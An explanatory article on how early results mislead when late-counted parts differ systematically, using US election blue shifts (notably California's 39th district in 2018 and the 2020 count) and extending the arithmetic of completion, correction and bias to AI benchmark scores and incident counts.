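# Blue shift in staged reporting: when early results of elections, AI evaluations and incident counts mislead

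## What staged reporting is, in elections and in AI

Staged reporting is the publication of a result in parts, with an early figure first and additions or corrections later. US election offices report votes this way, as do the companies and research groups that publish test scores for artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the organisations that keep counts of the harm such systems cause. An early figure can differ from the final one by chance, in either direction, and do little damage. Early figures mislead when the late part of a result differs systematically from the early part. This has often happened in US elections, where the ballots that officials count after election night have tended to favour Democratic candidates, a pattern that researchers call the blue shift.

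### California's 39th district, 2018

At 6 p.m. on 7 November 2018, the day after the election, the Republican Young Kim led the Democrat Gil Cisneros by 76,956 votes to 73,077 in California's 39th congressional district, a margin of 2.6 percentage points. CBS News' *Young Kim With Slim Lead Over Gil Cisneros In House Race* (2018) gave these figures "with all precincts reporting". This meant that the polling places had sent in their results, though it sounds as if the count was finished. Orange County, which supplied about two-thirds of the district's votes, still had more than 300,000 ballots to count, and it was unclear how many were for this race.

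Kim's lead of about three points then shrank almost daily. JoinCalifornia's *Gil Cisneros*, a page in an archive of the state's elections, puts it at 2,672 votes on 9 November, 839 on 13 November and 122 on 14 November. Cisneros moved ahead by 941 votes on 15 November, and the Associated Press projected him the winner two days later (KQED, 2018). The California Secretary of State's certified result gives Cisneros 126,002 votes and Kim 118,391, or 51.6 percent to 48.4.

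After that Wednesday evening, Kim gained another 41,435 votes and Cisneros gained 52,925, or 56 percent of the two candidates' late votes. Those late votes made up 39 percent of the whole count. Early on the morning of 7 November, Kim had led by 9,398 votes, more than twice her lead at 6 p.m., so any figure for how far the race moved needs a starting time.

Kim alleged fraud. *Why Do Election Results Change After Election Day?* (Li, Hyun and Alvarez, 2021) describes her argument that the uncounted ballots had to "nearly match" those already in the tally, and that anything well outside those percentages "could reflect foul play". Her expectation would be fair if the uncounted ballots were a random sample of all the ballots. Otherwise it is an early-count mirage, the mistaken belief that an early lead will last to the end of the count unless there is fraud. California's uncounted ballots are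 not a random sample, because the order of the count depends on how and when people vote, and young, non-white and first-time voters more often vote in the ways that officials count last.

### The order of an American count

Each state sets its own counting rules, but many count ballots in the order Orange County used in November 2018, when Li and colleagues followed its count stage by stage.

| Ballots | When they entered the tally | Approximate number |
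|---|---|---|
| Mail ballots that voters returned early | As soon as the polls closed | 360,000 |
| Polling-place ballots | Overnight, precinct by precinct | 280,000 |
| Mail ballots that voters returned on or close to Election Day | From the following day | 320,000 |
| Provisional ballots | More than a week after the election | 100,000 |

About two ballots in five therefore entered the tally after election night.

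The first batch of results appears quickly because officials start processing mail ballots before Election Day. California lets counties open and process them up to 29 days ahead, according to the California Secretary of State's *Official Canvass*, though nobody may see the results until the polls close. Machines can read polling-place ballots the same night, and these ballots need little further checking because poll workers found each voter's name on the roster before handing over the ballot.

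Officials still have to check mail ballots that reach the county on Election Day before counting them. They sort the envelopes, look up each voter's record and compare the signature on the envelope with the one on file. If the signature is missing or does not match, state law requires them to contact the voter, who can then correct the problem. In Orange County, voters dropped off nearly 200,000 mail ballots at polling places on Election Day alone. Li and colleagues estimate that adding the late mail ballots to the tally took 51 hours, including about 30 for sorting.

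Other mail ballots are still in the post when the polls close. California counts those postmarked by Election Day that arrive within seven days; in 2018 the limit was three days. Some states require ballots to arrive by Election Day, but the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that federal law does not. It voted five to four to uphold a Mississippi law that lets officials count ballots that are postmarked on time but arrive late, according to Ohio State University's *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Mississippi Law Permitting Counting of Mail-In Ballots* (2026).

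Provisional ballots come last. Officials set them aside until they confirm that the voter was eligible. In the typical case described in MIT Election Lab's *Provisional ballots*, a voter believes that she is registered but her name is not on the precinct's list. Her ballot goes into a special envelope, which officials open after the polls close only if they find that her registration is in order. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 required nearly all states to offer provisional ballots. California's officials must also establish that the voter did not cast a second ballot by mail or at another polling place, which is easier once they have processed the mail ballots. Many provisional ballots fail these checks. In 2018, Orange County's voters cast nearly 160,000 of them, and officials counted a little over 100,000.

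Voters nationally cast 1,290,670 provisional ballots in the 2024 election, or 0.9 percent of all ballots (Ballotpedia, 2025). Some 46.8 million people, about 30 percent of voters, voted by mail that year, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Data Brief* (2026). But mail ballots can shift a result after election night only if officials count them late, and a state where most people vote by mail may have few late-counted ballots if its voters return them early.

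The canvass is the official process after Election Day in which officials check, count and certify the remaining ballots and look for errors in what they have already counted. In California, for example, counties must tally one percent of their ballots by hand and compare the result with the machine count. They have 30 days to finish the canvass, and the Secretary of State certifies the statewide result 38 days after the election. Results are provisional until then. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission, which advises election offices, calls election-night results "unofficial and never final" in *Why do election results change after election night?* (2025). A television network that calls a race, or a candidate who concedes one, is relying on unofficial figures.

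### Where the term "blue shift" comes from

The name "blue shift" refers to the Democrats' colour on American election maps and goes back to Edward Foley, a law professor at Ohio State University. In *A Big Blue Shift*, Foley (2013) compared the initial returns with the certified results of every presidential election from 1960 to 2012, state by state. He found that since 2000, Democratic candidates had become more likely than Republicans to make large gains during the canvass. He did not claim to know the cause, but suggested the spread of provisional voting after the 2002 act, the growth of absentee voting, or some mixture of these and other factors.

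Foley wrote the Ohio State University blog post *Of Bouncing Balls and a Big Blue Shift* while Virginia was still counting the votes in its 2013 election for attorney general. The lead kept changing hands, and he could see no distinct trend in either direction. He wondered whether the blue shift might be peculiar to presidential elections.

The term "big blue shift" has since been shortened to "blue shift". In *Explaining the Blue Shift in Election Canvassing*, Foley and Stewart (2020) use "overtime votes" for votes that officials count after Election Day and "blue shift" for the growing tendency of those votes to favour Democrats. Here, a blue shift is a movement of the vote margin towards the Democratic candidate after a stated early point in the count, and a red shift is a movement towards the Republican. Either can occur without changing the winner, and neither term implies wrongdoing.

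### First figures in AI

An AI evaluation counts test items much as an election counts ballots. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare AI models, usually by the percentage each model gets right. One example is FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes it as several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, ranging from undergraduate to research level.

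To score a model's answers, evaluators need an answer key, which is the reference answers or checking code they use to mark each answer right or wrong. They also need a harness, which is the software, tools and limits within which the model works. On FrontierMath, the model may write and run Python programs, but each run stops after 30 seconds, and the model must submit its answer through a separate tool. For a related benchmark built on problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, Epoch AI (2026) gives each model one attempt per problem, capped at $300 and 72 hours. Changing the model, the harness or the answer key can therefore change the score.

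Developers also run safety evaluations, which test for dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour, such as helping a user break into a computer network or deceiving the person who gave the model its task. They commonly publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, its risks and the tests used to assess them. An incident database is a running list of events in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Its editors compile it from news stories and from reports that people send in.

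In each of these cases, a figure can come out before checking is finished. Evaluators post benchmark scores once the models have run, and may find faults in the problems or the answer key months later. A system card published on the day a model is released contains only what the developer, and any outsiders with early access, had time to measure. Everyone else begins testing afterwards. An incident database can show a total for last month that omits events no one has reported yet. The time between an event and its appearance in the database is called the reporting delay, and it affects the counts for the most recent months most.

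No law sets a date for AI benchmark scores or incident counts to become official, as California's thirty-eighth day does for election results. Readers often cannot tell whether the checking has finished, is under way or will ever happen.

### Completion, correction and re-measurement

A published figure can change for reasons that have little to do with one another.

Completion is a change that comes from adding units not yet counted. In the 39th district, for example, the votes in the Wednesday figure did not change, but more votes were added to them. Completion also occurs in an incident database when its editors learn in June of an incident from March and add it.

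Correction is a change that comes from re-marking or removing units already in the count. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. Scores on those problems were already public. A month later, a second version corrected 135 problems across the four tiers and dropped 12 others, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). An election recount can also produce corrections, because officials read the same ballots again and the totals may change.

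Re-measurement changes a score by running the test again, often with another version of the model or another harness. Suppose an evaluator let FrontierMath's Python programs run for ten minutes instead of 30 seconds, and the same model then solved more problems. The first score would still be accurate for the shorter limit. The electoral counterpart is a new election, in which voters may change their minds or stay at home.

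The categories can overlap. If a reference answer is wrong, evaluators can re-mark the model's stored answers, which is pure correction. If the problem was badly worded, the stored answers answer the old wording, so evaluators have to run the model on the new one. The revised score then mixes correction with re-measurement.

Late ballots complete a count, whereas most changes to published AI scores are corrections or re-measurements, so the comparison between them is limited. With late ballots, one can ask who cast them and how those voters differ from the ones whose ballots officials counted first. A corrected benchmark has no such late group. The direction its scores move depends on what was wrong with the problems and which errors the reviewers looked for. When someone repeats a test, the direction may depend on who repeats it and what they change. Incident counts are closest to the election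 case because they also grow as late reports arrive, although no one knows in advance how many are still to come, while a county knows roughly how many ballot envelopes it has left to open.

No published study appears to have applied the blue shift to AI reporting. The comparison is an inference from separate evidence about ballots and about benchmarks, model releases and incident records. In both fields, the question is when the late part of a result differs systematically from the early part, in which direction and by how much. A related practical question is how publishers can keep readers from mistaking partial figures for final ones.

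## When a late part moves the total: the arithmetic

Young Kim lost her lead in California's 39th district because many votes were still uncounted and those votes leaned towards Gil Cisneros. A one-line formula gives the shift in the total from the size of the late part and its lean. It works for any average reported in stages, whether of ballots or test items.

### The completion identity

Suppose that a share w of all the units is late. Let E be the average outcome of the early units and L the average outcome of the late ones. On a benchmark, a task counts as 1 if the model solves it and 0 if it fails, so the average is the share of tasks solved. In a race between two candidates, let a vote for one count as +1 and a vote for the other as −1, and the average is the first candidate's margin. The final figure combines the two parts in proportion to their size:

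final = (1 − w)E + wL

Subtracting E from both sides leaves the shift:

shift = w(L − E)

A late part moves the total substantially only if it is both large and different from the early part. Li and colleagues likewise call a large number of late votes "necessary but not sufficient" for a large shift, because the late votes must also differ in composition from the early ones. Kim's allegation of fraud rested on the assumption that L equals E.

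In Brazil's 2018 presidential election, the late votes differed greatly from the earlier ones but moved the total only slightly. *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?* (Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez, 2022) reports that Fernando Haddad won 27 percent of the first 93 percent of votes counted but more than 43 percent of the last 7 percent. That 16-point gap raised his total by 0.07 × 16, or about 1.1 points. In the 39th district, Cisneros's share of the votes that came in after 6 p.m. on the Wednesday was only 7.4 points higher than his share of the earlier votes. But the late votes made up 38.6 percent of the total, so his share rose by 0.386 × 7.4, or about 2.9 points. In a two-candidate race the margin moves twice as far as either candidate's share, so it shifted by 5.7 points.

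Anyone who knows the late share and both published figures can also work out how the late units split, using L = E + shift/w. Idrobo and colleagues describe Kim as 3 points ahead with 65 percent of the vote counted and 3 points behind at the end. Her margin moved by −6 points, so her margin among the late votes was 3 − 6/0.35, or about −14 points. The vote totals from CBS News and the California Secretary of State's *Statement of Vote Summary Pages* give a more exact answer of −12.2. Most of the discrepancy comes from the late share, which was 38.6 percent rather than 35. Because the calculation divides by w, it is very sensitive to rounding when the late part is small. With a late share of 7 percent, an error of one point in the shift becomes an error of about 14 points in L.

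All these quantities depend on when the late part starts. If it starts early on that Wednesday morning, Cisneros won it by 17,009 votes instead of 11,490. The choice of starting time can even change the direction of the shift. *One Shift, Two Shifts, Red Shift, Blue Shift* (Curiel, Stewart and Williams, 2021) tracked the national count in the 2020 presidential election. Measured from one hour after the polls closed, the count moved towards Donald Trump, but measured from 30 hours after, it moved slightly towards Joe Biden.

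The identity covers only completion, where late results are added to early ones. A change to the answer key alters the early average, so its effect follows a different formula. A plain count of incidents is a total, not an average, so late reports can only raise it. If a fifth of a month's incidents are still missing, the final count will be 1.25 times the early one, whatever the missing incidents are like. Statisticians have to estimate the missing share, which is called nowcasting.

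### When the leader changes

A late part can lean strongly against the early leader and still leave the leader in front. If E is the leader's early margin, the final margin falls below zero only when

L < −E(1 − w)/w

In votes, this means the trailing candidate must win the late part by more than the leader's early lead. Cisneros was 3,879 votes behind with 94,360 still to come, so he needed to win those by more than 4.1 points, and he won them by 12.2. By the same condition, the leader changes when the late share, w, exceeds E/(E − L). In this race that threshold was 17.5 percent, so Kim would have won if the late votes had split as they did but made up a smaller share of the total than that.

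The smaller the late share of the vote, the larger the margin the trailing candidate needs in it. To overturn a 3-point lead in the early votes, the trailing candidate must win the late votes by more than 3 points if they are half of the total, by more than 12 if they are a fifth, and by more than 57 if they are a twentieth. If the late votes are less than 2.9 percent of the total, they cannot overturn that lead even if the trailing candidate wins all of them.

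Li and colleagues add in a note that a shift changes the winner only if the race is also close, and that most shifts in the 2018 House elections were within 6 points. A shift that reverses a 3-point lead would go unnoticed in a race with a 20-point lead, so famous reversals are a poor guide to how often or how far results shift.

For a ranking of AI models, E is the leading model's advantage over the runner-up. If both models do worse on the late tasks by the same amount, both scores fall and the order stays the same. The order can change only if one model's score shifts more than the other's.

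### Chance error and bias

Suppose that officials had shuffled all 244,393 votes in the 39th district and counted them in random order. After 150,033 votes, Kim's margin would still have differed a little from the final one, by the luck of the draw. The standard error is the typical size of that difference over many such shuffles. It is approximately

standard error = σ√(w/n)

where n is the number of early units and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual outcomes vary. In a close two-candidate race σ is about 1, or 100 points of margin, so the standard error here is 0.16 points. About 95 percent of the shuffles would put the early margin within 0.3 points of the final one. The real difference was 5.7 points, more than 35 standard errors.

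A gap of that size comes from bias, not luck. Bias is the error that arises when early units differ systematically from the rest, as they do in California's vote count.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for this kind of error. Meng was writing about surveys and administrative records that miss part of a population, but a partial count has the same structure, with late units in place of missing ones:

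E − final = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of units on record, which in a partial count is 1 − w, and ρ is the correlation, across all units, between being early and having a high outcome. The right-hand side equals w(E − L), so this is the completion identity rewritten with the sign reversed. This form is useful because it isolates ρ, the link between timing and outcome. Without such a link, ρ stays close to zero and only chance error remains. Statisticians call missing data "non-ignorable" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself.

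In the 39th district, ρ was about 0.07. That is a weak correlation by ordinary standards, but it was enough that the 150,033 early votes predicted the final margin no better than a random sample of about 300 votes would have.

If the votes were in the same proportions, the early margin would be wrong by the same 5.7 points in a district of any size, but its standard error would shrink as the district grew. The standard error would be 1.6 points in a district a hundredth of the size and 0.016 points in one a hundred times larger. An analyst who judged the early margin by its standard error would therefore grow more confident in the wrong answer as the number of votes rose, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

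The standard error is too small because analysts calculate it from the number of early units and how much they vary, neither of which gives any information about L. Meng explains that nobody can estimate ρ from the early part alone either, because every unit in it is early. The information has to come from past rounds or from the late units. Suppose that, after counting the 150,000 early ballots, officials had drawn 1,000 of the late ballots at random and counted those before the rest. They could have estimated L to within about 6 points and the final margin to within about 2.4, which would have revealed the bias in the early count.

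Chance error shrinks as counting proceeds, because n rises and w falls. Bias shrinks only as the kinds of unit that report late enter the count, and some of it remains until the end if the slowest units are also the most unusual.

Chance error can turn into bias if the early result determines when to stop. This can happen when medical researchers end a trial early because the treatment looks good. The patients observed so far may be typical, but a trial is most likely to cross the threshold for stopping when chance has made the treatment look better than it is. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials. In those that stopped early, the true reduction in risk was about two-thirds of the reduction observed. A trial that ends at a date or sample size chosen beforehand is unlikely to have this bias, according to *CONSORT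 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials. Election offices likewise release their first results at a set time, when the polls close, regardless of who is ahead. But a developer who announced a partial benchmark score only when it looked impressive would introduce the same bias as stopping a trial early.

### Differences between groups and within groups

Curiel and colleagues distinguish two sources of the gap L − E in American counts. First, Republicans tend to live in smaller counties, which report faster than large cities, so late votes come disproportionately from Democratic counties. Second, mail ballots take more work to process than polling-place ballots, and Democrats used them more in 2020, so late votes can lean more Democratic than early votes even within the same county.

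Their example is a strongly Republican county where every Republican votes on Election Day and the few Democrats all vote by mail. If officials count the mail ballots last, even this county has a blue shift. If Democrats and Republicans voted by mail at the same rate, any blue shift in the state would have to come from differences between counties.

A formula can divide the gap between these sources. For each group, let a be its share of the early units and b its share of the late units, and let x and y be its early and late averages. Adding up over all the groups (the symbol Σ),

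L − E = Σ (b − a)(x + y)/2 + Σ (y − x)(a + b)/2

The left sum is the difference between groups, which arises because some groups make up more of the late part than of the early part. The right sum is the difference within groups, which arises because a group's late units have different outcomes from its early ones. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) traces this kind of split to Kitagawa, who in 1955 compared the overall rates of two populations with different age structures. Some of the gap may come from a group's weight and average changing together. The version above, which also appears in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), splits that portion equally between the two sums.

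Two invented counties illustrate the calculation. Margins are in points, and a positive margin is a Democratic lead.

| County | Share of early votes | Share of late votes | Early margin | Late margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60% | 20% | −20 | −10 |
| Slow | 40% | 80% | +10 | +20 |

Together the counties have an early margin of −8 and a late margin of +14, a gap of 22 points. Of these, 12 come from differences between the counties: (0.2 − 0.6) × (−15) + (0.8 − 0.4) × 15. The other 10 come from differences within them, because each county's late votes are 10 points more Democratic than its early ones. If 30 percent of all votes are late, the blue shift is 6.6 points, with 3.6 from differences between the counties and 3.0 from differences within them.

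The answer depends on the choice of groups. If an analyst sorted the same votes by ballot type instead of county, much of the difference within counties might become a difference between mail and in-person votes. The formula can therefore show where the gap appears under a given grouping, but not what caused it.

### An invented evaluation of 100 tasks

Suppose a developer tests Model A on 100 tasks, 50 short and 50 long. A program marks the answers it can check, and the developer publishes a score as soon as the program finishes. Human graders mark the remaining answers over the following month. Most short tasks have answers the program can check, and most long ones do not.

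| Tasks | Marked early | Solved | Marked late | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40 | 36 (90%) | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| Long | 10 | 5 (50%) | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| All | 50 | 41 (82%) | 50 | 19 (38%) |

The early score is 82 percent. The late tasks make up half the total and score 38 percent, so the shift is 0.5 × (38 − 82), or −22 points, and the final score is 60 percent. The score fell without any marking errors or changes to the early marks.

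If the developer treats the 50 early tasks as a random sample, the standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18/50), or 5.4 points. The 95 percent interval runs from about 71 to 93 percent, well above the final score of 60 percent. If the developer had chosen 50 tasks at random and waited for the graders to mark those, the early score would usually have been within 10 points of the final one.

Part of the 44-point gap between the early and late scores comes from the mix of tasks. Short tasks make up 80 percent of the early part and 20 percent of the late part, and long tasks make up the rest. The average of the early and late scores is 80 for short tasks and 40 for long ones, so the change in mix contributes −0.6 × 80 + 0.6 × 40, or −24 points. The remaining −20 points arise because the model scores 20 points lower on the late tasks of either length. This might happen if the program could not read answers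 that the model had left unfinished, so more of the failures had to wait for graders. The late part is half of the total, so the two effects shift the total by −12 and −10 points, or −22 together.

The developer could have removed one of these components on the first day, because it already knew that half of all the tasks were long. Giving the early scores for short and long tasks equal weight yields 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50, or 70 percent. This removes the 12 points due to the mix of tasks but leaves the 10 points that arise within the groups, which nobody can measure until the graders report. Similarly, knowing how many ballots each county has left helps an election analyst account for slow counties, but the analyst still doesn't know how a county's remaining mail ballots lean.

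Suppose the developer also tests Model B. It solves 34 of the 40 early short tasks and 5 of the 10 early long ones, for an early score of 78 percent, 4 points behind Model A. Of the late tasks, it solves 7 of the 10 short ones and 16 of the 40 long ones, or 46 percent. Because half the tasks are late, Model B has to beat Model A by more than 4 points on the late tasks to overtake it, and it beats it by 8. The final scores are 62 percent for B and 60 percent for A. A's score fell by 22 points and B's by 16, so a customer who chose between them on the early scores would have picked the model with the lower final score.

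### What makes a shift predictable

A large shift need not be systematic. Mankiw and Shapiro, in *News or Noise?*, studied revisions to early estimates of US gross national product, a measure of the country's total output. When the early figure showed no change over a quarter, readers could be only 80 percent confident that the final annual rate would lie between −2.8 and +2.8 percent. But Mankiw and Shapiro found that one could not predict the revisions, so readers had no reason to adjust the early figure up or down.

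A shift is systematic when the late part differs from the early part in the same direction round after round. To predict one, a reader needs to know what delays the late units, whether that cause still applies, and which way it has moved earlier results. California counts the same kinds of ballot last each time because of election law and the work of checking signatures.

Knowing why a count is moving is a better guide to how it will end than extending its trend. Idrobo and colleagues note that in Peru's 2021 presidential runoff, the totals moved left for most of the count as rural votes came in, then moved right in the final 3 percent. Those last votes came from Peruvians abroad, who lean right and whose ballots embassies send home by diplomatic pouch. Someone who knew these ballots would arrive late could have expected the shift that a projection of the trend would have missed.

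Past rounds can also indicate the size of an error. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, applied Meng's expression to a 2024 survey of 60,000 American adults that had too few Trump voters. The election later supplies the true figure for a poll, as late ballots do for a partial count. Chooi used the average ρ from the 2016 edition of the survey to correct the 2024 estimates of Trump's vote share in each state, without using the 2024 result. The typical error fell from 13 percentage points to 5. Chooi warns that the method probably worked so well because ρ was similar in both years, and that ρ may change, especially if the survey changes how it selects people.

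The developer in the invented evaluation could try the same thing. Model A's score fell by 22 points between the early and final figures, so the developer might subtract 22 from Model B's early score of 78 and predict a final score of 56. The actual final score is 62, so the prediction is off by 6 points, while the uncorrected score is off by 16. But if Model B had solved the late tasks as often as the early ones, its early score would have been right and the corrected score 22 points too low.

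## Evidence from election counts

Past counts help to predict a shift only if late votes lean the same way from one election to the next. Foley and Stewart examined how many votes officials counted after Election Day in presidential elections from 1948 to 2016, and the shift those votes produced. They found that a late vote favouring Democrats began to grow persistently in 2004. The blue shift is therefore a recent pattern, based on only the last four of the 18 elections.

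Foley and Stewart's early figures are the totals the *New York Times* reported on the Thursday after each election. Li and colleagues quote their reason for choosing Thursday, which is that its totals approximate what the candidates knew when they had to concede, declare victory or ask for a recount. But newspaper totals have their own delays. In a 2015 draft of the study, Foley and Stewart attributed some of the differences between states to the time news took to reach New York.

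### California's weight in the 2016 shift

A 2018 post on Election Updates, a blog hosted by the California Institute of Technology, compares the election-night and final counts of the 2016 presidential election. On election night, Hillary Clinton led Donald Trump by 1.02 points among 124.2 million votes. In the final count she led by 2.09 points among 137.1 million, a blue shift of 1.07 points. The late votes were 9.4 percent of the total, so by the completion identity Clinton won them by about 12 points. Her share fell slightly, from 48.14 to 48.02 percent, but Trump's fell further, from 47.12 to 45.93 percent.

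Nearly all of this movement came from California, where the tally rose from 8.8 million votes on election night to 14.2 million at the end. Clinton's lead there grew by only 1.72 points, so the state's late votes were 4 or 5 points more Democratic than its early ones. But those 5.4 million late votes were about two-fifths of all the late votes in the country, and she won the state by 30 points. They added about 1.8 million votes to her national lead, which grew by only 1.6 million in all. In the rest of the country, Trump led by 1.1 points both on election night and at the end.

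The national shift in 2016 therefore came almost entirely from a difference between states, because California, which is large and Democratic, counted slowly. Election Updates notes that most states had some blue shift, but outside California these did not add up to a national shift. A national figure is a poor guide to what will happen in a particular state, and vice versa.

### How far provisional ballots explain the shift

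The blue shift began to grow at the first presidential election after the 2002 act on provisional ballots, which suggested that these ballots might explain the growth. Voters who need them also tend to belong to groups that favour Democrats. Li and colleagues analysed a 2018 national survey in which 0.34 percent of respondents under 45 had cast a provisional ballot, compared with 0.17 percent of older respondents, though only 146 respondents in total had cast one.

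Early research linked the blue shift to provisional ballots. In a 2015 draft, Foley and Stewart compared states in the 2012 election and found that those with more provisional ballots had more late votes and a larger blue shift. They also examined Virginia's log of changes to its results in seven statewide contests. Provisional ballots persistently favoured Democrats, while the other votes added after Election Day did not.

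The finding changed when Foley and Stewart analyzed the 2016 election, the subject of the cross-state analysis in their March 2020 draft. States with more mail and provisional ballots again had more late votes. But their published article reports that the size of the blue shift was associated with a state's partisanship and not with the numbers of these ballots.

These results are compatible under the completion identity. A state could have many late votes and no shift if supporters of both parties cast provisional ballots at the same rate.

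Provisional ballots are also too few to account for the whole shift, since they made up only 0.9 percent of ballots in 2024. Even if officials had accepted every one, and those ballots had been 40 points more Democratic than the rest, they would have moved the national margin by less than 0.4 points. They can add to a blue shift, as they seem to have done in Virginia, without being its main cause.

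State partisanship correlates with the shift but does not explain it. Democratic and Republican states differ in their election laws, the size of their cities and the way their residents vote, and these influences are hard to separate by comparing about 50 states. Li and colleagues criticized cross-state research for this reason and studied a single county instead.

### Who voted late in Orange County

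Every precinct in Orange County follows the same counting rules, so differences in state law cannot explain why one precinct shifts more than another. Li and colleagues compared the margin in the last report on election night in 2018 with the certified margin for each of 1,115 precincts. In the race for governor, the Republican John Cox led the county by 6.9 points at the end of the night, but the Democrat Gavin Newsom finished ahead. About two-fifths of the county's ballots were counted after election night, so their margin must have been at least 17 points more favourable to Newsom than that of the earlier ballots. The margin moved towards him in 89 percent of precincts, whether he had been ahead or behind.

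Precincts where the share of late-counted ballots was 20 percentage points higher had, on average, a blue shift slightly more than one point larger. This was true of both late mail ballots and late polling-place ballots, most of which were provisional. The share of voters who had signed up to receive a mail ballot at every election made no difference. This may be why the number of mail ballots did not predict the shift across states, because that number includes the ballots that officials count first.

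Li and colleagues used the county's records of about 684,000 mail voters and 380,000 in-person voters to find out who cast the late ballots. These records are the main evidence that young, non-white and first-time voters tend to vote late. A survey of 3,840 mail voters gave similar results. Those under 45 were 11.9 percentage points more likely than older voters to return their ballots on Election Day, and non-white voters were 5.7 points more likely than white voters to do so. The survey's response rate was low, but the county's records do not depend on who chose to answer.

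Holding age, race and other characteristics constant, registered Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to return their mail ballots early, and both were 2 percentage points more likely than voters registered with neither party. Among in-person voters, Republicans were slightly less likely than Democrats to cast provisional ballots. The late ballots leaned Democratic mainly because of the young and non-white voters who cast them, rather than because Democrats in general were slow to vote.

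As Li and colleagues expected, precincts with more registered Republicans had larger blue shifts, since Republicans' ballots tend to enter the count early. But precincts with more registered Democrats also had larger blue shifts, even though Democrats' ballots tend to enter early too, and the data could not show why.

In North Carolina and Colorado, too, young, non-white and unaffiliated voters were more likely to return mail ballots that reached officials on or after Election Day. But few North Carolinians vote by mail, while Colorado conducts its elections almost entirely by mail, so similar habits can produce shifts of very different sizes.

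Even in California, counts from earlier elections were a better guide to the direction of the late shift than to its size. In the June 2018 primary for governor, in which candidates of all parties compete on one ballot, the Democrats' combined lead grew by 2.46 points after election night. Election Updates suggested before the general election that a shift of "a point or two" in California's congressional races could affect control of the House. In November, the margin in the 45th district moved by 7.3 points, from a Republican lead of 3.3 to a Democratic win by 4.0. A candidate can also lose vote share in the late count while their party gains. Antonio Villaraigosa, a leading Democrat in the June primary, lost 0.16 points as the late ballots were counted.

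### The 2020 count, hour by hour

Totals published two days after an election do not show how the count changed on election night. To follow the 2020 count from the start, Curiel and colleagues copied the *New York Times*' online results about every 20 minutes and filled gaps with archived copies of its pages. They measured time from the closing of the polls in each state, so their national totals combine states at the same stage of counting and do not match what television viewers saw at any one moment.

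| Presidential election | Early point | Movement from there to the final count |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Thursday after Election Day | 0.75 points towards Barack Obama |
| 2016 | Thursday after Election Day | 1.02 points towards Hillary Clinton |
| 2020 | 30 hours after polls closed | 0.17 points towards Joe Biden |
| 2020 | One hour after polls closed | Towards Donald Trump, as Biden's share fell from 56.8 to 52.3 percent |

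The 30-hour mark is close to the Thursday benchmark, though Curiel and colleagues caution that time zones keep the two from being strictly comparable. They also define their 2020 measure as Biden's share of the two-party vote, whereas the blue shift is usually a change in the margin. If 0.17 is a change in share, the margin moved by 0.34 points, still only a third of the 2016 figure. Their 2016 figure differs from the 1.07 points that Election Updates calculated, but by too little to affect the comparison.

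The national shift in 2020 was small even though more people voted by mail than ever before. About a tenth of the total vote was still unreported 24 hours after the polls closed, much as in 2016, so there was no shortage of late votes. But more states had red shifts than in other recent elections, and these offset some of the blue shifts.

Biden's lead in the first hour came from mail ballots that officials had processed before the polls closed. Many Election Day votes then came in, and six hours after the polls closed his share was 0.91 points below its final level. It recovered slowly as officials counted the remaining mail ballots.

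Georgia went through all three stages. Its first report, 26 minutes after the polls closed, had Biden ahead by 109,587 votes to 88,626. The second, 20 minutes later, added 59,213 votes for Trump and 21,774 for Biden. Trump then led until Biden overtook him at 4:47 a.m. on Friday and narrowly won the state. Georgia took seven hours to report 99.5 percent of its Election Day votes, but 80 hours to report the same proportion of its mail ballots. Its count shows a red shift if measured from the first report and a blue shift if measured from the second.

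Votes reported after the first few hours favoured Biden because of both where they came from and how people had cast them. Three hours after the polls closed, counties that Trump won had reported 70.4 percent of their votes, compared with 60.6 percent in counties that Biden won. The Biden counties took about two weeks to catch up. Within the average county, officials had reported a larger proportion of Trump's votes than of Biden's by the fourth hour, and a measurable difference lasted for 30 days. Both patterns were reversed in the first hour.

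The choice of starting point for measuring the shift matters most on election night. Curiel and colleagues found that 45 states shifted in the same direction whether the shift was measured from 16 hours after the polls closed, roughly noon on Wednesday, or from 30 hours. The gap between early and final results varied much more across states one hour after the polls closed, with a standard deviation of 9 points, than at 24 hours, when the standard deviation was 1.8 points.

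### Where late votes helped Republicans

In Michigan and Pennsylvania, counties reported Trump's votes faster than Biden's for a full day in 2020. In eight other states, including Arizona, California and Colorado, counties reported Biden's votes faster for several hours before Trump's caught up. All eight except Montana had mailed a ballot to every registered voter. Curiel and colleagues think it likely that Biden's supporters returned their ballots sooner and that officials had them ready when the polls closed. Democrats' preference for voting by mail could therefore make early results favor either party, depending on when officials processed the ballots.

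Late votes have continued to help Republicans in many states. Pantazi (2026), in *Charted*, an Axios guide to the midterms, compared early and final counts for each election year from 2020 to 2024. In 19 states, including Arizona, Florida, Pennsylvania and Texas, the early count was more Democratic than the final one every year. In nine states it was more Republican every year, and in 13 the direction varied. The comparison does not show how large the shifts were.

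Pennsylvania is on the first list, even though Biden came from behind to win it in 2020, presumably because Pantazi's early point falls in the first few hours of the count, when Biden was ahead. Li and colleagues describe results that favoured Biden until 10 p.m., a Trump lead from about 11 p.m., when 40 percent of the votes were in, and a Biden recovery from the next morning, when about 75 percent were in. A benchmark on Wednesday morning would put Pennsylvania's 2020 count in the opposite group.

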